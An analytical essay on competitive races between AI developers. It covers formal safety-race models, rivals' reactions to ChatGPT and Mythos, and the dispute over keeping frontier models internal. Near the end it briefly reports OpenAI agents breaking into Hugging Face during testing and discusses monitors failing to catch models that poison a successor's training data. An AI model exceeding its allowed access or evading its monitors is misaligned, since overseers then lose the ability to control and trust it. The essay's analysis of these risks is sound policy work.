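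Accounting for unreleased models could reverse the order of the American developers. Judged by public models, Anthropic was two or three months behind OpenAI in late May 2026. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since about March, and OpenAI's staff presumably also had something newer than GPT-5.5. When two companies' public models are that close, the one that appears to be behind is actually ahead if it holds its models back three months longer than the other.

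## Formal models of racing with hidden or known capabilities

A developer's lead affects its rivals only through what they know or guess about it. A laboratory that thinks a competitor is just behind may skip testing to stay in front, while one that thinks it is far ahead can take more care. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races to find out whether developers are more careful when they can see each other's progress or when they can't.

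### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that several later ones build on. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level, since the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

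A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ. Its expected payoffs are:

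- s − Δ if it overtakes, since that is the chance that its own AI works
- s(1 − e) if it stays behind, since the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower

The follower is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking. If it were any less careful, it would be taking risks for nothing, because it wins anyway. So the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. For e = 0.8:

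| Leader's advantage Δ | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether it overtakes or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0.2 |

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model. It also shows that the follower chooses safety (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.05 when the lead is 0.2. The follower's score then equals the leader's, so the leader can't take any more care without losing.

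### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in skill and resources matter much more than cutting corners.

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of beating its one rival. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2e).

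A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e), so stronger teams take more care. When everyone's capability is known, the leader chooses Δ/e as before. In all three cases safety can't exceed 1. The report's formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams with e = 0.8:

| μ | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
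| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. But when each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is known, even two strong teams will be reckless if they are nearly level. This is the most dangerous case when μ is large, because the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are nearly level falls only as 1/μ.

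The table only partly supports Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the more the teams know, the greater the danger. The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability than when they know nothing, but in the first two rows it is slightly safer when they also know their rival's. The paper mentions this exception, for low μ and low enmity. With two teams and e = 0.8, full knowledge is the more dangerous case only when μ is above about 1.54.

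The exception matters because real developers don't fit the first column. The report's description of research groups as effectively ignorant of their own ability to build AI was plausible in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it was. OpenAI can now chart its own progress from GPT-3.5 to its latest internal model. The relevant comparison is therefore between the second and third columns, for which the model has no general answer.

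The percentages are also averages over many possible races. With μ = 1, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.625. If they then learned both capabilities, the leader would take more care in the quarter of races where its lead is above 0.5, and less care in the rest.

### Luck, and mistakes about the rival

In the original model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and her or his co-authors made the result partly a matter of luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

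P = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In this formula e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 5 and 98% if m = 20.

When m is low, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so teams take more care. This effect is strongest for two teams that know they are close, because they take the greatest risks when m is higher. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the race is safer with public capabilities when m is below about 6 and with private ones when m is above that.

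They suggest that m is high when a new technology is an iteration of an old one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. If so, knowing that they are evenly matched is more dangerous for two laboratories scaling up a familiar kind of model than for two laboratories trying out competing ideas.

Secrecy can also lead a team to overestimate its rival. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built up its own force quickly. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

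In the model's private-information case, teams don't know their rival's capability but are right about the range it could lie in. A team that is wrong about its rival's capability can do worse. If e = 0.8, a leader that is 0.4 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.125 instead of 0.5.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme as an example of secrecy calming a close race, because the programme did not prompt rivals to build their own weapons. This is a poor example because South Africa was far behind the two superpowers. The launch of Sputnik is a better example, though it illustrates the danger of open competition. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but sped it up after the Soviet launch and put a satellite in orbit four months later.

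### Races in which firms can respond

Teams in these models choose their level of safety once, so they can't react to anything they learn later. In a longer race, a firm might slow down provided its rival does too, and it would need to see whether the rival had done so.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than g.

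Whether they do so depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The results are:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep pacing however long their models stay hidden.
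- In between, they can keep pacing only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough.

The delay matters because a firm can race in secret until its rival sees the deployed model. If the delay is L, the firm gains a lead of L(1 − g). With a delay of six months and g = ½, the lead equals three months of progress at top speed, and the rival can no longer prevent it.

The permissible delay is longer when the danger is greater. In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and the discount rate to 3. With these values, a constant hazard of 0.6 allows a delay of about 0.09 units of time, while a hazard of 0.9 allows about 0.61. Nobody has fitted the model to real laboratories, so these units can't be converted into months. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so two firms might still race even when the delay is short enough for pacing.

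In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops development cannot resume. A firm has reason to continue as long as the percentage gain in profits from further development exceeds the chance of losing everything. If another month would add 2% to profits, the firm continues when the risk of disaster is 1%, but at 3% it would prefer to stop, provided that its rival stopped too. When firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to follow in time if it stops first.

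Faster detection can also do harm in this model. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. If the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, while a larger improvement restores it.

These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues because the teams learn different things at different times. A team that learns just before a final decision that its rival is level has a reason to gamble. If it instead learns early that a rival has sped up, it can respond, and the prospect of that response gives the rival less reason to speed up.

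### Showing a lead and giving it away

A release shows rivals how far ahead the developer is, and it may also help them catch up. The two effects can be separated with Alder and Birch, the invented firms from earlier, in the original two-team model with e = 0.8 and μ = 1. The table gives the safety level of Alder, which wins each time:

| Alder's and Birch's capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both are known | Both are known, and Birch has closed half the gap |
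|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 and 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

In the first race, secrecy hides how close the firms are, which keeps them from finishing recklessly. In the second, disclosure makes no difference, so all the harm comes from what Birch learns by imitation. In the third, both firms are weak, and Alder takes more care once it learns that Birch is even weaker.

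Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treating openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good both for people alive today and for future generations. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. The leader might then lose if it used any safety method that slowed it down or reduced performance.

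Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use the technology. He also pointed out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even after publishing it. The catch-up lag measures roughly that period. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to attract researchers, who like to work where they can publish and build a reputation.

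Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the hidden period by following a firm's internal research and revealing its position but not its methods. This would help less if the firms turned out to be nearly level and each had only one decision left to make. It is also hard to disclose an ability without giving rivals useful information. GPT-3 and o1 both showed rivals that an approach was worth pursuing.

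*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a particular kind of technology. The gap between them shrinks, as it does when a rival copies a released model, but a developer that puts its model on sale gets no such promise from its competitors.

A larger lead isn't always safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Stafford and co-authors, in which a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In its model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. The formula Δ/e can't represent a laggard that deploys without catching up, because it includes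 only the winner's precautions.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems directly. In its model, public release leads to a "Red Queen's race", in which everyone's abilities rise but no one is better protected, while a temporary gap in capability improves welfare. This supports holding AI systems back for a time, but the evidence is thin because the capabilities the model needed as inputs couldn't be observed. A panel of language models, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated them from benchmark results.

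### Where real laboratories differ

The original model assumes a single prize, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell competing models, and a company that loses one round can still do well. That should lower e. With a lead of 0.2, reducing e from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. The single-prize assumption may fit better if a developer believes that the first company to automate AI research will permanently leave the rest behind.

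There are also more than two competitors. With e = 0.8, μ = 1 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 59% to 79%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise found that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift them from safety to speed. So if imitation brings in new competitors, it can increase the danger as well as narrow the leader's advantage.

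Laboratories can earn income before the race ends, as OpenAI did by selling access to its models long before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes such income by dividing the race into rounds and sharing out a market benefit in each, in proportion to the teams' speed. If skipping precautions made a team twice as fast as its careful rival, the team would take two thirds of the income in every round. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, income gives firms something to lose in a disaster. Revenue therefore encourages caution only if a firm expects to lose more from an accident than it earns by being fast.

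Easy imitation narrows the lead, which makes the leader less careful. But it also makes winning less valuable, because a rival will soon have something similar, and this makes the leader more careful. If a release halves Δ from 0.4 to 0.2 and also halves e from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. How a release changes the danger depends on which of the two falls by a larger proportion, and no one has measured either for any laboratory.

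The original model also leaves out the time between building an AI and releasing it. If the prize goes to the first company to release, a company loses part of its lead with every month it spends testing a finished model. Amodei's belief that Anthropic gave up the lead in consumer AI by withholding Claude fits this case. If the main benefit comes from internal use, a company can delay release without losing much, but its staff are already running the model and taking whatever risks come with that. Its rivals may be doing the same with their own unreleased models. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side then benefits less from its own care.

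## How rivals reacted to releases and rumours

The race models assume that a team either knows a rival's capability or doesn't, but real developers get partial information from launches, gossip and leaks. A rival's sudden popularity may also alarm them more than its technology does. ChatGPT is the best-documented example. There is also a claim that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a rumour about Claude, a chatbot that Anthropic had not released.

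### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Other companies took these steps over the next five months:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red" |
| January 2023 | Google proposes a faster safety review; Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI |
| February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot Bard; Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing |
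| March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public; Anthropic launches Claude |
| April 2023 | Google merges its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind |

According to Neuron Makers, The New York Times reported the "code red" on 21 December, three weeks after the launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams across the company. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had become less involved in daily business, returned to review its AI plans. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by late January Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harm, and that Meta employees were circulating memos to urge faster approval there too.

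Google already knew what language models could do before ChatGPT came out. It had LaMDA, and anyone with an API account could test OpenAI's models. The release showed Google that a million people would sign up for a chatbot in five days, and that they might ask it things they used to ask a search engine. Timnit Gebru, a former ethics researcher at Google, suggested in January 2023 that the company might now see a threat to its core business and decide to take a risk.

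Image generators offer a rough comparison with ChatGPT. OpenAI and the startup Stability AI had opened theirs to the public earlier in 2022, while Google held back, and Zoubin Ghahramani was still defending that policy four weeks before ChatGPT's release. Rivals' release of an impressive product had not been enough to change Google's policy when the product didn't threaten search.

Google would probably have launched a chatbot in 2023 even without ChatGPT, given its staff's memos and former engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that it had planned to release LaMDA. ChatGPT more likely affected when Google launched and how much it checked the product first. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood their uses and misuses.

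The merger of the laboratories is harder to credit to ChatGPT. DeepMind was already interested in chatbots, having published its own, Sparrow, that September. The Economist reported in early February that DeepMind was putting more resources into language models. The embarrassment of December may have sped up that shift.

Microsoft was OpenAI's ally. According to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, it had given up on its own assistant, Cortana, and was relying on the partnership.

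Microsoft had evidently decided to spend heavily on OpenAI before ChatGPT's release, although Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, written three years after it, lists the $10 billion investment among the chatbot's consequences. The Information says it reported the planned investment in 2022, and that Elon Musk complained to Sam Altman of a "bait and switch" after reading the article. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit, dates that message to October, before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may still have hurried the deal.

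The Economist counted $2.7 billion raised by generative-AI startups in 110 deals during 2022, although ChatGPT was public for only the last month of that year. Google researchers had already left to found companies such as Character.AI and Adept. No one can know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but this suggests the race would still have started, somewhat later.

Anthropic's decision depended more directly on OpenAI's. If Anthropic was waiting for someone else to go first, as Amodei says, without ChatGPT it would presumably have waited until another company released a chatbot.

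### The rumour about Claude

In June 2026 Reuters published an investigation, carried by Daily Sabah, of the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, they said, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get OpenAI's ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

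An outside commenter on the forum copy of Anthropic's March 2023 post about its views guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The commenter called this a best guess among many and gave it only about a 30% chance of being true.

Reuters has much better evidence than that, though it consists of anonymous recollections from three and a half years later. These support the claim that a rumour moved the launch date, but not the commenter's stronger idea that Claude inspired the product, because OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman was reportedly already working on a chat interface, and other employees on a "super-assistant". Two weeks was also very little time to collect trainers' conversations and do several rounds of tuning, so OpenAI must have done most of that work beforehand. It is also unclear how good OpenAI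 thought Claude was, or whether it expected Anthropic to release it.

An email from the time makes the story more believable. On 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". Willison reproduces the text from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit. But since Altman was already thinking about being first, a rumour about another company might have had the same effect as the one about Claude.

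Altman told the board he thought an early release of a free model that anyone could run would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. ChatGPT seems to have had the opposite effect. This may be because a free model leaves newcomers with less to sell, while a popular chatbot on one company's website shows them that there are customers.

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to attract many users. Some of them bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2023). Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes Helen Toner, a director at the time, as saying that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". *OpenAI board learned of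 ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she repeated this in court in May 2026. A rushed launch would explain why the board didn't know, but so would Toner's own explanation, that Altman habitually withheld information.

If OpenAI had not heard the rumour, it might have released its chatbot in March 2023, three and a half months later than it did, and running on GPT-4. The jump in ability would have looked larger, and rivals would have been further behind at release. This assumes OpenAI would have kept to the March date, which it had only considered.

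If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic's unreleased model helped to start the race that Amodei says he withheld it to avoid. Another commenter in the forum exchange had ranked ways of building a model by how much they speed up the field. Keeping the model completely secret would speed it up least, letting competitors learn of it would speed it up more, and demonstrating it publicly or releasing it would speed it up most. Anthropic apparently wanted complete secrecy, but a competitor heard about the model.

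### Restraint as a costly signal

A company that promises to be careful gives its rivals little reason to believe it, because the promise is free. *Decoding Intentions*, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET published in October 2023, looks for signals that deserve more trust. A signal is costly if the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price for backing down or failing to deliver. CSET describes four kinds:

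- Tying hands means making a public commitment, for example to test models before release.
- Sunk costs come at the start, as when a developer builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future, as with a commitment to continuing verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

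The paper classed Anthropic's delay of Claude as an installment cost because the company risked losing future revenue. It took the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off, and to encourage the rest of the industry to be careful.

Observers can learn from a delay whether a company is careful only if careless companies would find it too expensive to imitate. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $50 million. A careful company loses $30 million by waiting, since it values the extra time for testing, and a careless one loses $80 million, so only the careful company will wait. If the careless company would lose just $40 million, both will wait, and observers can't tell from the delay which is careful.

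Anthropic's sacrifice in delaying should be judged by what it could have expected to lose at the time, even though the sacrifice looks very large now. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew that a chatbot could attract 100 million users in two months. If Anthropic expected a modest product, it believed it was giving up much less than the paper's readers would assume.

The delay also could not have reassured anyone as a signal while it lasted, because Anthropic did not publicly explain it until March 2023. In November, OpenAI apparently heard about a chatbot, without any assurance that Anthropic would keep holding it back. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the further problem that a company can easily send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. A developer with a disappointing chatbot can also say that it is holding back out of caution, though Anthropic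 at least had a working product to show soon afterwards.

One objection to the delay is that it achieved very little, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Suppose Anthropic could have launched Claude at the end of August 2022, and that it would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. Waiting then postponed that excitement by three months. If OpenAI had heard no rumour and had launched in mid-March, the delay would have been six and a half months, so the rumour removed about half of what secrecy might have achieved. This assumes nobody else would have launched first, which Lemoine's account of Google's plans gives some reason to doubt. Few people could have used the extra months to prepare, since hardly anyone outside the laboratories knew what was coming.

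Toner co-wrote the paper. Altman rebuked her by email for endangering OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and wrote that criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight", according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism. Toner says he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

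Axios (2023) names the paper as one source of the tension that preceded Altman's brief dismissal that November. It was probably not the main one, because Toner says the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him. The writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), considered the paper a pretext that would have let Altman remove Toner and gain control of the board. The journalist Karen Hao traced the conflict back to ChatGPT's launch, telling Tech Policy Press that OpenAI had always had drama but the stakes had been lower before. Whatever his motive, Altman treated public praise for a competitor's restraint as damaging, which suggests that a reputation for restraint had some value.

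A company has to work to maintain such a reputation. Anthropic later loosened its core safety policy as competition grew, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety". CSET's theory predicts this kind of reputational damage, which Anthropic evidently considered acceptable.

### Mythos, leaked and then announced

Anthropic withheld another model in 2026, and this time the public knew about it. A discussion of *The Claude Code Source Leak* notes that an accidental leak of Anthropic's unpublished files led to press reports on 26 March that the company was testing a model called Mythos. On 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start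 before less careful developers had anything equivalent.

Withholding Mythos was a better signal than the 2022 delay, because outsiders could see Anthropic turning customers away. But in explaining why the model was too dangerous to sell, Anthropic also advertised its capabilities to competitors. If Anthropic had said nothing on 7 April, rivals would still have known about Mythos from the leak, but they would have known much less about it.

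OpenAI released its comparable model, GPT-5.5, later that month. Because of the leak, OpenAI could have begun reacting before the announcement. But an outside tester already had GPT-5.5 a week after the leak, and no company pretrains a large model in a week. Mythos can at most have influenced when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and with what restrictions.

Restriction did become more common that spring. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article of 24 April on leading companies that were limiting access to their most capable models, and gives GPT-Rosalind as another example. Other companies may have followed Anthropic's example, as Toner and her co-authors had hoped they would with Claude. Alternatively, several companies may have developed models with dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology at about the same time and restricted them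 independently.

### Faster launches and thinner papers

According to Tech Brew (2026), OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform for managing AI agents, on 5 February 2026, a few hours before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.3-Codex in less than an hour. The companies were also arguing over Super Bowl advertisements that week (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI must already have had its model ready, so the short interval is evidence of its launch planning, not of how fast it could copy Anthropic.

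Changes in research take longer and probably matter more. Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic could hardly have ignored these models for long, since DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025, so OpenAI's example may have saved Anthropic only a few months. Around late 2025, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex.

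New generations of models have also arrived faster. OpenAI took 34 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Competition is one likely cause, but more computing power and better research tools would also shorten the intervals. The intervals also depend on which models OpenAI chooses to give a new number.

Developers now publish less about how they build their models. Before ChatGPT, the papers on Gopher, LaMDA, Chinchilla and PaLM all gave the size of the model. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave neither the size nor the details of training, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. The trend began before ChatGPT. In January 2023, the Philadelphia Inquirer described the big technology companies as having become more secretive in recent years, and DeepMind had held back its Gopher paper for about nine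 months.

Secrecy makes it harder to recruit researchers. The Economist pointed out that many leading scientists had joined companies only on condition that they could keep publishing, and that researchers who change employers take their expertise with them. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and training method, which was easier for DeepSeek, as it was catching up, than it would have been for OpenAI, which had a lead to protect.

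## The dispute over keeping the best models internal

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published rival plans for slowing AI development. Mills had reported the week before that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep a dangerous model from the public, but the developer's own researchers would still be using it. Much of the dispute is about whether that would make anyone safer.

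### Safeguards that aren't ready

The simplest argument for holding a model back applies when the model could do serious harm in the wrong hands. If the developer can't yet stop determined users from getting dangerous help, but could after a few more months' work, waiting prevents harm while sacrificing relatively little. Anthropic used this reasoning when it paused the general release of new frontier models that autumn. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company's misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models.

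In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous inside the company, where it may help build its successor. He compares keeping such a model internal to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous to take to the park. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to detect agents poisoning the next model's training data. He thinks the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model work on its successor.

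Patel's argument isn't quite right, because a model can be dangerous in public simply by doing what people tell it to. A perfectly obedient model would be fairly safe with honest researchers but unsafe with millions of strangers, some of whom would spend days looking for a prompt that gets past its refusals. The argument works better against a company that holds a model back because it can't monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while the company was testing them, so keeping the public away didn't prevent the break-in. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, since it also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

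### What a delay gives followers and defenders

Another argument for keeping a model internal is that a release helps rivals catch up, which leaves the leader less time for safety work. Rivals see what is possible and can train on the model's answers. It is doubtful that a larger lead improves safety, because it makes a race safer in some formal models and more dangerous in others. A release also helps rivals less when they are already nearly as capable. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but within 16 days of the announcement OpenAI had a model that did as well on AISI's simulated network attack.

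A company that withholds a model can also lose some of its lead in the market. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

Followers can also get an unreleased model by stealing it. Acharya and Delaney point out that a country that steals an internal model reaches the frontier at once, which it can't do by stealing public models. The longer a company keeps its best model internal, the longer it has to guard against such a theft. Acharya and Delaney cite a RAND security scale with five levels, of which the first is enough to deter hobbyists and the fifth should keep out the world's most capable attackers. Google described Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level.

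The argument about defenders is more persuasive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Acharya and Delaney apply the term to the time between an ability's appearance inside a company and its public release. They suggest that security firms could use the unreleased model during that time to find and patch flaws before attackers can use a public one.

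According to Amodei, Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February 2026, and until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. In October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had about four months before Anthropic sold a model of this class to the public, and about four more before anyone could download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

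Holding Mythos back may not have lengthened those eight months. If GLM-5.3 would have appeared in October anyway, releasing Mythos in February would also have put it eight months ahead. The delay only changed who had the ability during the first four months, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April probably reduced even that benefit. Defenders outside the partner group could read Anthropic's system card, but they couldn't use Mythos to check their own software. If a developer tells nobody what its internal model can do, outsiders get no time to prepare.

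### The case for releasing early

Sam Altman argued for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 post. He reasoned that people and institutions learn to live with a technology by using it, and that they cope better with many small changes than with one large one. If a company withheld its progress, that progress would eventually reach them all at once. At Epoch's average rate of progress, a developer that waits a year between releases presents the public with a step almost twice as large as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. With a release every three months, each step would be a quarter the size of the yearly one.

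The argument for releasing models in small steps assumes that the early steps do little damage, but one small step may be enough to let a model write working cyberattacks. Frequent releases can also make rivals hurry, as ChatGPT's did, so the steps are smaller but come faster. OpenAI itself now makes exceptions, and built the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks.

A related argument is that outsiders find faults and abilities that the developer missed, as GPT-3's users did when they got it to build websites. Patel also expects public use to help developers improve their models' alignment. One reply is that outside evaluators can examine a model without a release. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". But Mowshowitz says that the laboratories haven't given evaluators full access of this kind, partly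 to protect their intellectual property.

Evaluators and users would probably find different faults. A small team of evaluators can't try as many things as millions of users can, but users never see the model working on its developer's code and training systems, where Patel thinks an untrustworthy model would be most dangerous.

The remaining argument is that a company with an internal model much better at research, programming and hacking than anything on sale gains an advantage over everyone else, and few outsiders will know about it. Patel thinks a duty to release would prevent power from concentrating in the leading AI company.

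Releasing a model would reduce its developer's advantage, but perhaps not by much. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) describes a company's advantage as the quality of its model multiplied by how well the company can use it. After a release, the developer would still have more computing power and more practice than its customers, but outsiders would at least find out what the company had.

Some insiders favour limited access to the best models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a proposal to offer advanced models through business, scientific and mathematical applications, without making their full capabilities public. That would bring in revenue and spread some of the benefits, but customers would learn little about what the models could do outside those applications.

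### Why a leader might stop releasing

A company usually has to sell access to a model to earn money from it, but a model that speeds up research is valuable even if nobody outside the company uses it. Acharya and Delaney argued in August 2025 that a company with such a model has strong reason to keep it internal, because selling access would give competitors the same help. They mention that Google was already using AI to write over a quarter of its new code and had given its engineers an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data.

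Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, said something similar in public a year later. He wrote on 5 September 2026 that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a product that had just gone on sale, and "some" plans could mean a few features, but his remark is still good evidence that people at OpenAI see exclusive access as valuable.

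A rough calculation shows when exclusive access would matter. Suppose an internal model makes research m times as fast as the best public model does, and its developer has exclusive use of it for g months. Compared with an otherwise equal rival, the developer gains

(m − 1) × g months of progress

If research goes 30% faster for three months, the developer gains 0.9 months of extra progress. If the speed doubles, it gains three months, and it could gain as much again with each new model.

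Global News reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But that figure includes all of Anthropic's AI help, some of which rivals also get from public models, so the speedup from the internal model alone (m) must be lower. Liberty asks whether a private lead grows faster than the technology spreads. Nobody has published the measurements needed to answer that.

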